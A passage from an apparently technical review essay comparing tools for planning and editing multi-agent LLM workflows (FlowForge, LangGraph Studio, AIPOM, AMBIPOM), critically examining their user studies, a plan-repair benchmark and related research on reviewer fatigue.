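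Bai and colleagues also had each model inspect the code and predict how many tokens the repair would take. The predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. The researchers suggest that such a forecast could warn someone that a job looks expensive, but it can't serve as a price quote. FlowForge's writing tasks are probably more predictable than software repair, because the agents have less to explore. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast of the remaining cost as the agent works. That could help someone decide whether to stop a run, but it comes too late to help choose between plans.

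Token use is not a good guide to time either. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the multi-agent tasks took the longest to finish despite moderate token use, and attributes this to delays in coordinating the agents. The single-agent tasks were of different kinds from the multi-agent ones, so the result doesn't show that teams are slower. *RoboTeam* (2026) gave the same tasks to four systems for controlling robot arms, one with a single agent and three with multiple agents, all using the model gpt-6.1-sol. Each system completed between 27 and 29 tasks, but the multi-agent systems were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent on the typical task that both completed. Two of the multi-agent systems used 1.9 and 1.7 times as many tokens as the third, which brought in extra agents only when there was work to share. A comparison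 like FlowForge's is most useful when designs succeed about equally often, as they did here, because the choice then depends on time and money.

### A data story about films

One of the paper's case studies, which Hao and colleagues developed with the LLM researchers they had interviewed, shows how far structure can guide the choice of workflow when quality matters. In it, the user has a dataset about films and wants a workflow that produces charts and a narrative about the films.

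FlowForge proposes several plans, and the user spends the most time on one with only two subtasks because it should be fast. The user tries five agent assignments for that plan and develops only some of them into runnable workflows. Across the whole tree, the fewer subtasks a plan has, the more agents the user tends to give each step. The user is managing the total cost this way, and can do so from the glyphs alone.

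The user then runs the workflows, rates the results and arranges the designs by rating and by topic. The stories end up on different topics, such as film genres and what influences revenue. Neither more steps nor more agents consistently led to better stories. The glyphs had shown the user which designs would be cheap, but not which would produce good stories.

This is one user's experience with one dataset, and the ratings are the user's own. The quality of an LLM workflow's stories can also vary from run to run, and Hao and colleagues don't report how many runs each rating covers. But the result agrees with the larger studies of agent teams.

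Hao and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o in a single prompt. GPT-4o wrote a story about box office performance that included an irrelevant chart comparing two websites' film ratings. The researchers present this result as evidence for FlowForge, but the comparison favors FlowForge because its user could make several stories and keep the best. A fairer test would have asked GPT-4o for the same number of stories.

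### The study against LangGraph Studio

Hao and colleagues then compared FlowForge with LangGraph Studio, a tool from the software company LangChain for viewing, running and debugging multi-agent workflows. They recruited seven men and two women, all with some prior knowledge of such workflows. Seven participants were aged 18 to 24, and the other two were under 35.

Each participant used both systems, in random order and after a tutorial on each. Both times, the task was to build a workflow that writes a script for a 25-second video introducing a research paper. Participants started from scratch, and the researchers explicitly encouraged them to create and compare several workflows. They thought aloud as they worked, and stopped when they were satisfied or 25 minutes had passed. Afterward they filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale and gave an interview.

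| Average rating out of 7 | FlowForge | LangGraph Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 5.78 | 4.56 |
| Easy to learn | 4.78 | 3.78 |
| Confident in using it | 5.78 | 4.78 |
| Useful for exploring designs | 6.22 | 3.56 |
| Useful for creating workflows | 6.11 | 5.44 |

The largest gap by far was for exploring designs. For creating a workflow, participants thought LangGraph Studio was nearly as useful.

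Participants took 9.89 minutes on average to create and run their first workflow with FlowForge, and 18 minutes with LangGraph Studio. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 5.96 to 13.82 and 13.40 to 22.60 minutes, barely overlap. Two people never got a workflow running in LangGraph Studio, and the researchers counted them as taking the full 25 minutes. The other seven must have averaged 16 minutes, so the difference doesn't depend on those two. Hao and colleagues report a *p*-value of .003 for the difference and a *t* statistic of −8.1, which is presumably a misprint because it is the difference in minutes.

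With FlowForge, eight of the nine made more than one workflow. They also used a wider range of structures. Of the 35 FlowForge subtasks the researchers examined, eight used discussion, seven reflection, seven redundancy and five supervision. All 22 subtasks in the LangGraph Studio workflows used a single agent. Parallel subtasks were rare, with three in FlowForge and one in LangGraph Studio.

### How people explored

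With both systems, participants wanted a working version before they looked at alternatives. Once they had one in LangGraph Studio, they kept its structure and reworded individual agents' instructions, much as the experts had described. In FlowForge, eight of the nine then tried different task plans and compared the workflows on measures such as quality and latency.

Participants found the suggestions for task planning accessible and said those introduced new ideas. They described the ones for agent assignment and agent optimization as more "technically oriented." Someone like the council member could probably judge whether a plan needs another step but might not know whether reflection or discussion suits it better.

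One participant followed the guidance's suggestion to write detailed expertise into the agents' personas, and the output improved. Another found a workflow too slow and used the guidance to compare the latency of different patterns, then switched from discussion to redundancy and ran some subtasks in parallel. Hao and colleagues report that this cut the running time without reducing quality. Design fixation would have prevented this change, which the user found by comparing designs on speed.

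### How much of the difference comes from the comparison system

It is hard to build a workflow from scratch in LangGraph Studio. When LangChain announced the tool in *LangGraph Studio* (2024), users needed at least a Python file that already contained a workflow, and development still happened mainly in code. The tool's strengths were in running and debugging. A developer could pause after each step, change an agent's response partway through and continue from there. The study's main measures didn't test these features.

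FlowForge, by contrast, used GPT-4o to write the plans, choose the patterns and fill in the agents' instructions. The faster first workflow may therefore come mostly from automatic drafting, and a plain text box connected to the same model might have saved nearly as much time. Automatic drafting could also explain the variety of patterns, because FlowForge suggests one for each subtask and a participant could end up with a discussion or a reflection by accepting the draft. Hao and colleagues don't report how many patterns the participants chose themselves. The stronger evidence that people explored more comes from after the first draft, when most of them asked for other task plans even though they already had a workflow that ran.

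LangChain has since renamed the tool *LangSmith Studio*. LangChain says users of the current version can describe the agent they want and have the software draft its instructions and suggest its connections. A new comparison would probably show a smaller time difference. It would also test the tree and the scatter plot better, because both systems would write the first draft.

### The claim about quality

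Hao and colleagues write in their introduction that FlowForge helped users produce higher-quality outputs than the comparison system did. They report no measurement that supports this. They say they analyzed the workflows' overall quality, but give no scores for it from independent graders or participants. The questionnaire asked about the tools, not the video scripts. The remaining evidence comes from the two participants who fixed a problem, and neither case compares FlowForge's output with LangGraph Studio's.

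Blind grading would have been easier here than in the AgentCoord study because everyone did the same task with both systems. Two people never finished in LangGraph Studio, so they would have had no script from it to grade, but the other seven would have had one from each system.

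## AIPOM and AMBIPOM: editing a plan graph by hand and by targeted request

FlowForge and AgentCoord are most useful to someone who wants a different plan, but often only one part of a plan needs repair. AIPOM and its successor AMBIPOM, plan-graph editors from the industry research lab Megagon Labs, are better suited to such repairs. Their designers also gave people faulty plans and graded the results, which neither Pan and colleagues nor Hao and colleagues did.

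### AIPOM: a chat beside a graph

Kim and colleagues presented AIPOM in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. In the chat panel, the user describes the goal and asks for changes in writing, and the planner revises the plan. In the plan panel, the user edits the graph by hand. They can add or delete a box, drag an arrow from an output to an input, give a step to another agent or change that agent's settings. They can also start an edit, such as adding a box with a rough description, and click "Help" to have the planner finish it.

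After a run, each box shows what its agent produced. The user can overwrite that output and rerun only the steps that depend on it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user looking for machine-learning jobs in Atlanta gets a plan with three steps: search for postings, extract the details and summarize them. The search returns only five postings, so the user changes the search agent's settings to return ten. The user then notices a job in Palo Alto and types a request to filter out jobs outside Atlanta, and the planner inserts a step to do this. The original plan had looked reasonable, and the user found out that it needed a filter only after running it.

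Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study with nine people from an industry research lab, all of whom had worked with LLMs. The researchers took 12 school math problems and damaged a correct plan for each, for example by removing a step or adding a wrong arrow. Participants saw some plans as text and others as graphs. They responded to the text plans in writing, and to the graphs either in writing or by partly editing the graph, after which the planner completed the repair. With four tasks per person in each arrangement, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

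| Plan and feedback | Faulty plans accepted as correct | Right answer after the repair | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text plan, written feedback | 8 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 174 seconds |
| Graph, written feedback | 4 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 150 seconds |
| Graph, edits by hand | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 155 seconds |

A graph makes some faults easy to see, such as a missing arrow, as one participant remarked. But people accepted four faulty graphs when they responded in writing and none when they edited by hand, even though the graphs looked the same. Perhaps people look harder at a plan when they have to change it themselves, or perhaps it was luck. The final answers hardly differed between the two methods.

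Every plan in the pilot was faulty, so a participant who objected to all of them would have been right every time. The study can't show how often people try to fix a plan that has no faults. Participants also never saw what the planner did with their feedback, so they couldn't reject a bad revision.

### AMBIPOM's three axes

He and colleagues presented AMBIPOM in May 2026 at the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems. It keeps AIPOM's two panels and adds more ways to change a plan, which the researchers classify by mode, scope and level. The mode is either a written request that the planner interprets or a direct change to the graph. The scope is either the whole plan or a part that the user selects. A low-level edit is a single operation, such as deleting an arrow, while a high-level edit combines several, such as merging three boxes into one.

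AIPOM let users choose only along the first axis. Cocoa, another co-planning tool, also lets people edit a plan by hand, but as a list of steps.

The formulas in the paper show what each kind of change leaves alone. Let *P*₀ be the current plan and *P*′ the new one. With global feedback, the planner receives the whole plan and the user's request, and writes the whole plan again:

*P*′ = planner(*P*₀, request)

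With targeted feedback, the user first selects a part of the plan, *S*₀:

*P*′ = planner(*S*₀, request) ⊕ (*P*₀ \ *S*₀)

Here *P*₀ \ *S*₀ means everything in the plan except the selected part, and ⊕ means joining the two parts back together. The planner rewrites only *S*₀, and the software keeps the rest unchanged. AgentCoord kept only the steps before a branch unchanged.

With direct manipulation, no language model takes part, and the software applies the user's edits exactly as they are:

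*P*′ = apply(*P*₀, edits)

In the formula for targeted feedback, the planner's input doesn't include *P*₀. He and colleagues deliberately withheld the rest of the plan and the earlier conversation because irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format. The drawback is that the planner rewrites a part without information about the whole plan's purpose, unless the user includes it in the request. *DataFlow-Harness* (2026) describes a similar editor for data pipelines that does the opposite. Before each chat turn, it gives the model the current state of the whole pipeline, including any changes the user has made by hand.

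### A plan with a fault in one step

One task in the AMBIPOM user study was to find the distance in kilometers between the birthplaces of two basketball players, the winners of the NBA's Sixth Man of the Year award in 1995 and 2023. AMBIPOM has four agents for such tasks, which specialize in web search, math, code and common sense. He and colleagues don't print the faulty plans that participants received, but suppose one looked like this:

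| Step | Agent | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Find the award's winner in year_1 | year_1 = 1995 | player_1 |
| 2 | Search | Find the award's winner in year_2 | year_2 = 2023 | player_2 |
| 3 | Search | Find the coordinates of player_1's birthplace | player_1 | coords_1 |
| 4 | Search | Find the coordinates of player_2's home arena | player_2 | coords_2 |
| 5 | Code | Calculate the distance in kilometers between coords_1 and coords_2 | coords_1, coords_2 | distance_km |

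In the graph, arrows run from step 1 to step 3, from step 2 to step 4, and from steps 3 and 4 to step 5. The plan doesn't name the players because AMBIPOM's planner isn't allowed to include facts that the agents haven't found yet. The code agent handles step 5 because the math agent's prompt allows only basic arithmetic, and calculating a distance on a globe normally requires trigonometry. A user who didn't know this could easily assign the step to the wrong agent.

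The fault is in step 4, which looks up an arena instead of a birthplace. The user selects that box and types, "Find where the player was born, then look up that city's coordinates." AMBIPOM sends the planner the selected box, the request, and the arrows that cross the border of the selection. One arrow brings in player_2 from step 2, and another carries coords_2 to step 5. The planner might return two boxes in place of one:

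| Step | Agent | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Search | Find the city where player_2 was born | player_2 | city_2 |
| 4b | Search | Find the coordinates of city_2 | city_2 | coords_2 |

The name city_2 is new, and the planner could have picked any other because nothing outside the selection uses it. But it had to keep the name coords_2, because step 5 needs an input with that name. If the planner had called the final output birthplace_coords instead, no step would produce coords_2, and the planner couldn't change step 5 to match because step 5 lies outside the selection. AMBIPOM's prompt therefore requires the planner to keep every input and output at the border of the selection exactly as it was, since otherwise the new part doesn't fit back into the plan.

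Fixed borders also restrict what the user can ask for. If the user wanted the driving distance instead, step 5 would probably need the names of the cities, so steps 3, 4 and 5 would all have to change. A user who selected only step 4 would be asking for a change the planner isn't allowed to make. He and colleagues cite this as a reason targeted feedback is harder to use, since people must work out which steps to select as well as how to word the request.

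A step with a matching border can still be wrong, however. The faulty step 4 took player_2 as input and produced coords_2, as it should.

The fastest repair here is probably to click step 4 and replace "home arena" with "birthplace" by hand. Targeted feedback makes more sense when a repair needs several new boxes and arrows.

### Merge and split

AMBIPOM's high-level edits let the user rearrange boxes without redrawing every arrow. A merge combines several selected boxes into one, and a split divides one box into two that run in sequence. Both keep the existing connections to the rest of the graph.

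AMBIPOM allows a merge only for what He and colleagues call an "interface-closed" part of the graph, presumably to prevent loops. For example, if the user merged steps 2 and 5 but left out step 4, the new box would have to supply player_2 to step 4 and also wait for coords_2 from it, so neither could start.

Both operations also have automatic versions, in which the planner works out the new boxes and the user types nothing:

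edits = planner(selection), then *P*′ = apply(*P*₀, edits)

Automatic split and merge are similar to targeted feedback, according to the prompts in the paper's appendix. The planner gets the same general instructions about borders, but a fixed instruction to split the selection or to merge it into exactly one box replaces the user's request. An automatic split can produce more than two boxes. It's convenient when a step is too big, but it gives the planner no information about what is wrong. Splitting the faulty step 4 might produce one step to find the player's arena and another to find the arena's coordinates.

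### The user study

He and colleagues recruited 13 volunteers from one industry research lab in the United States. All of them used LLMs at least daily. Each person did eight tasks, four with AMBIPOM and four with a baseline that had global feedback and low-level edits but no targeted feedback, merging or splitting. The tasks came in four matched pairs, so that each person did one of each kind with each system:

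- an arithmetic word problem
- the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces
- the average number of chapters in the books of a series
- the average tuition at the top five universities on one coast

For each task, participants received a plan that could contain errors, revised it, ran it and submitted an answer. One researcher graded the answers and plans by hand, and a second checked the grades. Arithmetic answers had to be exact, while distances and chapter counts could be off by up to 10 percent. Any tuition figure in the tens of thousands of dollars was accepted as reasonable. Plans earned up to three points for containing the essential steps. In the basketball task, these were identifying the players, finding their birthplaces, and getting coordinates and computing the distance.

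| Average | Baseline | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a correct answer | 0.712 | 0.635 |
| Plan completeness, out of 3 | 2.904 | 2.808 |
| Minutes per task | 8.163 | 8.256 |
| Mental effort of editing the graph, out of 7 | 4.385 | 3.923 |
| Mental effort of written feedback, out of 7 | 4.000 | 3.154 |
| Graph edits matched what I intended, out of 7 | 6.385 | 6.231 |
| Written feedback matched what I intended, out of 7 | 5.615 | 5.769 |

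He and colleagues had expected the advanced tools to produce better plans, but they didn't. The researchers only describe these differences and don't test whether they could be due to chance. Participants did 52 tasks with each system, so the success rates mean 37 correct answers with the baseline and 33 with AMBIPOM. This gap is too small to show that the advanced tools did harm, but there is also no sign that they helped.

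The tools made the work feel easier. The drop in mental effort from 4.385 to 3.923 applies only to editing the graph, and amounts to a total of six scale points across 13 people. The drop for written feedback was larger, though the paper emphasizes it less.

The completeness scores suggest why better editing tools might not improve the answers. AMBIPOM's plans lost ten of a possible 156 points, so at most ten of the 52 plans lacked an essential step. Yet 19 answers were wrong, so at least nine of them came from plans that contained every essential step. The same calculation gives at least ten for the baseline. The cause may have been an arrow to the wrong input, a bad instruction or an agent that found the wrong fact. The planner ran on GPT-4o and the agents on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so some of these mistakes would probably be rarer with today's models.

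He and colleagues count one result in favor of targeted feedback, which took fewer "conversation turns" (3.404 per task against 3.615). They define a turn as a round of changes that ends in running one step or the whole plan, so people using targeted feedback ran things slightly less often. They also performed more operations, about 45 per task against 30.

Among the advanced tools, automatic merging and splitting were associated with better final plans and more correct answers than targeted feedback. But participants chose their own tools, and they may have used targeted feedback for faults that were harder to fix.

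According to the conference summary of the paper by He and colleagues, the study shows that people "can effectively supervise multi-agent plans at the process level." The experiment compared two systems with different editing tools, both of which displayed the plan graph and the output of every step. No group of participants had to work from the final answer alone, so the experiment didn't test whether process-level supervision is more effective than that.

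### Effort, control and the risk of a spoiled plan

Participants typically made a large change with a written request, fixed the details by hand and ran the plan again. Asked for their overall favorite, five chose the automatic merge and split, four chose targeted feedback and four chose global feedback. Nobody chose editing by hand, even though participants kept using it to finish what the planner had started.

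These choices reflect a trade-off between effort, control and risk, according to He and colleagues. Hand editing was predictable but laborious, because the user had to draw arrows and fill in inputs one at a time. Global feedback took one sentence, but the planner might change anything, so the user had to check the whole plan afterward. One participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear that it would "blow up" the plan. Targeted feedback confined changes to the selected part, and the automatic operations restricted them further because the planner could only merge or split. For changes to the plan's structure, seven of the 13 participants preferred the automatic operations. For changes to its meaning, such as clarifying a vague step, preferences were almost evenly divided among the four tools.

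This trade-off depends on how good the planner is. If global feedback almost always did what the user asked, there would be less reason to select a part of the plan first. In the researchers' separate automated tests, targeted feedback protected the rest of the plan better but was less likely to restore the correct plan. Users who chose it to avoid unwanted changes may therefore have made it more likely that the plan stayed wrong.

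Ten of the 13 participants went through the graph box by box, deleted what seemed unnecessary and ran the plan only once it looked right. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find the faults. Both groups ended up in the same cycle of requests, hand repairs and new runs. He et al. don't report which group did better, and three people would be too few to tell. Running a faulty plan caused little more than a short wait in these tasks, but reviewing first matters more if a step sends an email or spends money.

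Participants sent the planner 178 written messages. Of these, 169 were commands, for example to split a box into a certain number of steps or connect one box to another. The other nine, sent mostly during debugging, described a problem and left the planner to find a solution.

So people mainly used the language model to carry out repairs they had already worked out. This gives them control, but the repair can only be as good as their diagnosis. Suppose a user sees an implausible distance in the basketball task and tells the planner to split step 5 into smaller calculations. Even if the planner does this perfectly, step 4 will still look up the arena. Describing the problem instead, as in "the distance should be between birthplaces," would give the planner a chance to find the fault in another step. This works better with global feedback, because a planner that receives only the selected box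 can't check the other steps.

### Rising trust and declining checks

Before the study, participants rated their trust in LLM responses at an average of 3.62 out of 7. After using AMBIPOM, they gave an average of 5.538 to the statement that they trusted the automatic merge and split to make appropriate changes. He and colleagues describe this as an increase in trust, but the two ratings measure different things, since someone can reasonably doubt an LLM's factual answers and still trust it to split a node in a plan.

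Meanwhile, participants checked less as the session went on. Early on, they often recalculated numbers by hand or read the intermediate results. In the second half, they hurried to finish and tended to accept outputs that looked plausible. They had rated their habit of verifying LLM output at 5.31 out of 7. He and colleagues call the combination a "trust-fatigue paradox."

The researchers observed this decline but didn't count checks, so its size is unknown. Fatigue is a likely cause, since sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Participants also repeated the same four kinds of task in the second half, and may have learned which results were worth checking. The decline probably doesn't explain AMBIPOM's lower score, because about half the participants used it first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to measure such a decline, including tracking whether a reviewer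 disagrees with the agent less often over time, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. The study followed 400 people on the website GitHub who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, and the study didn't directly measure code quality.

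People can also get better at checking within a session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes introduced a bug that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 10 of 36 such bugs in the first round. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. Finding out that they had missed something may have made people more careful, though practice could also explain the improvement. An interface for agent plans could give similar feedback by telling users when an answer they accepted is later found to be wrong.

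### Previews and automatic checks

He and colleagues conclude that better tools for writing changes aren't enough, because users still have to check each change and whether it fits the rest of the plan. They propose that the software preview each revision before applying it, marking the affected boxes and arrows, especially at the border of the selected part. One participant had asked for such a "visual difference." AMBIPOM already lists the boxes that a revision added or removed, but in the chat panel, not on the graph. They also propose automatic checks for boxes that connect to nothing and for inputs that don't match any output. Warnings would appear only when a change looked risky, and the software could offer to repair simple faults with one click.

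The researchers haven't tested these proposals. The closest evidence comes from a study of *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a tool for reviewing the plan of a single coding agent. Users attach comments to parts of the plan, and the tool highlights their own edits and saves each version. Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They felt more in control with Waypoint (4.13 against 3.25 out of 5), and more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to test it. But reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes on average instead of 8.2. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without help, and every implementation passed the study's tests of the required behavior, which were too easy to reveal any difference in quality.

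Felder and colleagues also checked whether the changes participants had asked for appeared in the finished code. The agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check its work against the plan and record evidence, which may account for much of this difference.

Automatic compatibility checks would reliably catch some faults. In the basketball plan, a check would detect if no step produced coords_2, but it wouldn't detect that step 4 looks up an arena, because all the names match. *Agentproof* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its tool for checking agent workflow graphs, which can verify how the steps connect but not whether an agent's output is true.

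A passed check may reassure people too much. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality. Of the 71 solutions whose bugs had passed those checks, participants still handed in 43 without fixing the bugs. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Every task in the experiment had automatic checks, so it can't show whether people would have looked more closely without them.

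## The AMBIPOM benchmark: whether a planner makes the change it was asked for

A person can control a plan through written requests only if the planner can work out what each request refers to, change that part, and leave a plan that still runs. The AMBIPOM user study couldn't isolate the planner's mistakes, because participants chose what to ask for and some of their requests may have been wrong. He et al. therefore ran a second experiment without participants, in which they knew the right repair in advance. The planner was again GPT-4o, and the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

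### Damaging a correct plan

The benchmark starts from 200 correct plans, 50 for each of the four kinds of task in the user study. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, and their plans had produced the right answer when run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the questions for the other three kinds, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Every plan has at least five steps and five arrows.

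To create a test item, He and colleagues applied an edit in reverse and generated a written instruction for undoing the damage. If they deleted a step, the instruction was to add it back. If they split a step in two, the instruction was to merge the halves. There are seven types of repair:

- adding a step
- rewording a step
- giving a step to a different agent
- merging two steps that run in sequence
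- merging two steps that run in parallel
- splitting a step into a sequence
- splitting a step into parallel steps

Each of the 200 plans supplied one item for each of the first five types. Only some had a step suitable for splitting, and those added 150 items, for a total of 1,150.

Each item has only one accepted answer, so a planner can lose points for a different repair that works just as well.

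### What the measures count

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn the revised plan's structure into the correct one. *BPMN Assistant* (Licardo, Tanković and Etinger, 2025) uses the same measure for business-process diagrams and counts each step or arrow added or removed as one change. For example, three steps of the library plan are Visits, Costs and Calculation, and the first two each send a figure to the third. If the planner instead returned a chain from Visits to Costs to Calculation, the distance would be 2, because the arrow from Visits to Costs would have to be removed and one from Visits to Calculation added. If the planner left out Costs, the distance would also be 2, because the step and its arrow would both have to be added.

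Semantic similarity compares the wording of the steps with that of the correct plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stability is the share of steps outside the damaged part that the revision leaves unchanged. Execution accuracy is the share of revised plans that give the right answer when run, and He and colleagues measured it only on the arithmetic plans.

Execution accuracy is the most informative of these measures. A plan can have a graph edit distance of zero and still look up an arena instead of a birthplace. Semantic similarity stayed between 0.978 and 1.000 throughout, even for one type of repair after which almost every plan gave a wrong answer. *WorkflowPerturb* (2026) tests such measures by altering correct workflows in controlled amounts, for example by removing a set number of steps or paraphrasing them. A good measure's score should change when steps are missing but not when they are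 only paraphrased.

### Whole-plan rewriting did best

GPT-4o revised the plans in four ways. The first two, whole-plan rewriting and targeted rewriting, worked like AMBIPOM's global and targeted feedback. The third was targeted rewriting in which GPT-4o could also see, but not change, the rest of the plan. In the fourth, GPT-4o returned a list of edits, such as "add this step" or "delete that arrow," and the software applied them in order.

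Execution accuracy on the arithmetic plans was as follows:

| Repair | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, full plan in view | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Reword a step | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Change the agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge steps in sequence | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Merge parallel steps | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
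| All repairs | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

All four methods did about equally well at rewording a step, but their scores differed more when the repair changed how steps connect. Whole-plan rewriting scored exactly 0.860 on four of the five repairs, which suggests that this was close to the highest achievable score and that the agents got the remaining problems wrong even with a sound plan.

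He et al. don't report how the damaged plans would have scored without repair. Some of the damage may have been harmless. For instance, a code agent can often do a math agent's arithmetic, so the scores for changing the agent may be a poor measure of the planner's skill.

The averages also exclude revisions that the software rejected. Whole-plan rewriting had none. In targeted rewriting, the new part did not fit the rest of the plan in 28 of 1,150 cases, or 16 when the planner could see the full plan. Lists of edits contained an invalid operation in 53 of 250 cases. Counting rejected revisions as wrong answers lowers accuracy on the arithmetic plans from 0.553 to 0.436 for edit lists and from 0.545 to 0.536 for targeted rewriting.

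Most of the bad targeted rewrites still fit back into the plan. When the repair was to add a step, 47 of the 50 arithmetic plans passed the check at the border between the rewritten part and the rest of the plan, but only six of those gave the right answer. A user who saw that the revised part fit would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

### Why a selected part is hard to rewrite

For example, suppose the basketball plan is missing the step that finds the second player's coordinates, along with the arrows into and out of it. The user selects the step that identifies the player and asks for a new step after it, to look up the coordinates of the player's birthplace. The planner can write that step, and it would run, but nothing would use its result. No arrow now runs from the selected part to the distance calculation, and the planner isn't allowed to add one because the border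 has to stay as it is. The planner also doesn't see the rest of the plan, so it has no information about the distance calculation or the input it needs, coords_2.

The border also limits merging parallel steps. For example, a correct plan might have one step that prices an order, while the damaged version has one step that prices the shirts and another that prices the shoes, each sending its figure to the next step. The merged step must still send two figures because two arrows cross the border, so the plan can't return to its original shape. An extra arrow wouldn't necessarily make the answer wrong, however, and He and colleagues don't explain why targeted rewriting got only one of these 50 plans right. The automatic merge, which participants in the user study liked, got none right.

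Missing context clearly caused some of the planner's errors. Showing it the full plan raised accuracy from 0.128 to 0.378 for adding a step and from 0.020 to 0.400 for merging parallel steps. It slightly lowered accuracy for changing an agent, which somewhat supports the designers' worry that extra detail distracts the model.

The frozen border is a less likely cause of the errors. He et al. also tried letting the planner change the inputs and outputs at the border, and accuracy fell to 0.187, or to 0.506 when the planner could see the full plan. Even for rewording a step, accuracy fell from 0.900 to 0.420 when the planner couldn't see the rest of the plan, probably because it changed names that steps outside the selection still relied on. A flexible border would help only if the planner could also change the steps outside it, which would be close to rewriting the whole plan.

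The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions differed. For whole-plan rewriting they gave the numbers of the steps to change, while for targeted rewriting they referred only to the selected region. GPT-4o was therefore told exactly where to make the change in both conditions, and the 0.840 for whole-plan rewriting applies only when the request identifies the steps. People do sometimes write such requests, and participants in the user study often used wording such as "copy node 1". Someone who typed "the distance looks wrong" would be asking much more of the planner, which would have to find the relevant steps itself. The result suggests a design that the benchmark didn't test directly, in which the user selects a region on the graph and the software tells the planner which steps were selected but still lets it change the others.

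### Lists of edits

A list of edits is useful for oversight because the user can read the planner's proposed changes before the software makes them. The lists also left every step outside the damaged part unchanged. But GPT-4o's edits often stopped matching the plan partway through a list, since each edit has to fit the plan as the previous ones left it. For example, merging two consecutive steps means removing two boxes, adding one and redrawing the arrows. Of 50 edit lists, 23 contained an invalid operation and only 10 led to a correct answer.

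Licardo and colleagues got better results from the same basic idea. Their software lets a model edit a process diagram by calling five functions that add, delete, move, update or redirect elements. They tested nine models on 40 edit requests, and each did at least as well with the functions as it did by rewriting the whole diagram. GPT-4o succeeded on 55 percent of requests with the functions and 30 percent by rewriting. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 83 and 75 percent, and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet both were 85 percent.

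Part of this advantage exists because the alternative was to rewrite the diagram in XML, a wordy format in which a small slip can make the file unreadable, while the functions worked on a much simpler format. But two features of the software would probably help a plan editor as well. When the model deletes an element, the software automatically reconnects the neighbors, so the model has fewer arrows to keep track of. The software also checks the model's output and returns any error for correction, whereas an invalid edit in the AMBIPOM benchmark ended the attempt. The poor score for edit lists may therefore be due as much to the editing commands as to the approach.

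### Requests in people's own words

Every instruction in the benchmark describes the correct repair. In *Conversational Process Model Redesign*, Klievtsova, Kampik and colleagues (2025) tested less careful wording. They showed 64 people pairs of small process diagrams and asked them to write the instruction they would give a chatbot to turn one into the other. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large then carried out the requests by rewriting the diagram, and a result counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

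Averaged over the models, the request worked 90 percent of the time for inserting a task, 88 percent for splitting one and 51 percent for merging tasks. It worked 17 percent of the time for making two tasks run in parallel and 7 percent for making a task conditional. The diagrams and repairs differ from AMBIPOM's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but whole-plan rewriting evidently isn't safe for every structural change.

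Some failures came from unclear requests. "Add task E" doesn't specify where the task goes, and one person referred to "the previous question," which the model hadn't seen. Klievtsova and colleagues also tried having the model classify and restate each request before making the change. This produced the right diagram less often, about 80 percent of the time for inserting a task and 63 percent for splitting one. But it let the model recognize some requests as too vague to carry out, and the researchers suggest that the software should then ask a follow-up question. In AMBIPOM, a vague request produces a new plan without a follow-up question.

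### What stability is worth

Targeted rewriting scored 1.000 for stability, as its design guarantees. Whole-plan rewriting scored between 0.973 and 1.000, depending on the repair. For a plan with five steps outside the damaged part, a score of 0.973 means about one altered step in every seven or eight revisions. The participant who feared that a global request would "blow up" the plan was probably overestimating the danger, at least for plans this small. Targeted rewriting was slightly more stable than whole-plan rewriting but much less correct.

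The benchmark tests only one revision at a time, but small unrequested changes can accumulate. If each rewrite preserved 98 percent of the steps it wasn't asked to change, and the changes were independent, about 82 percent of those steps would keep their original form after ten rewrites. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that errors accumulated similarly in long editing jobs across 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of a quarter of the document's content. The errors were sparse, severe and easy to miss. The documents were not agent plans, but they included graph diagrams.

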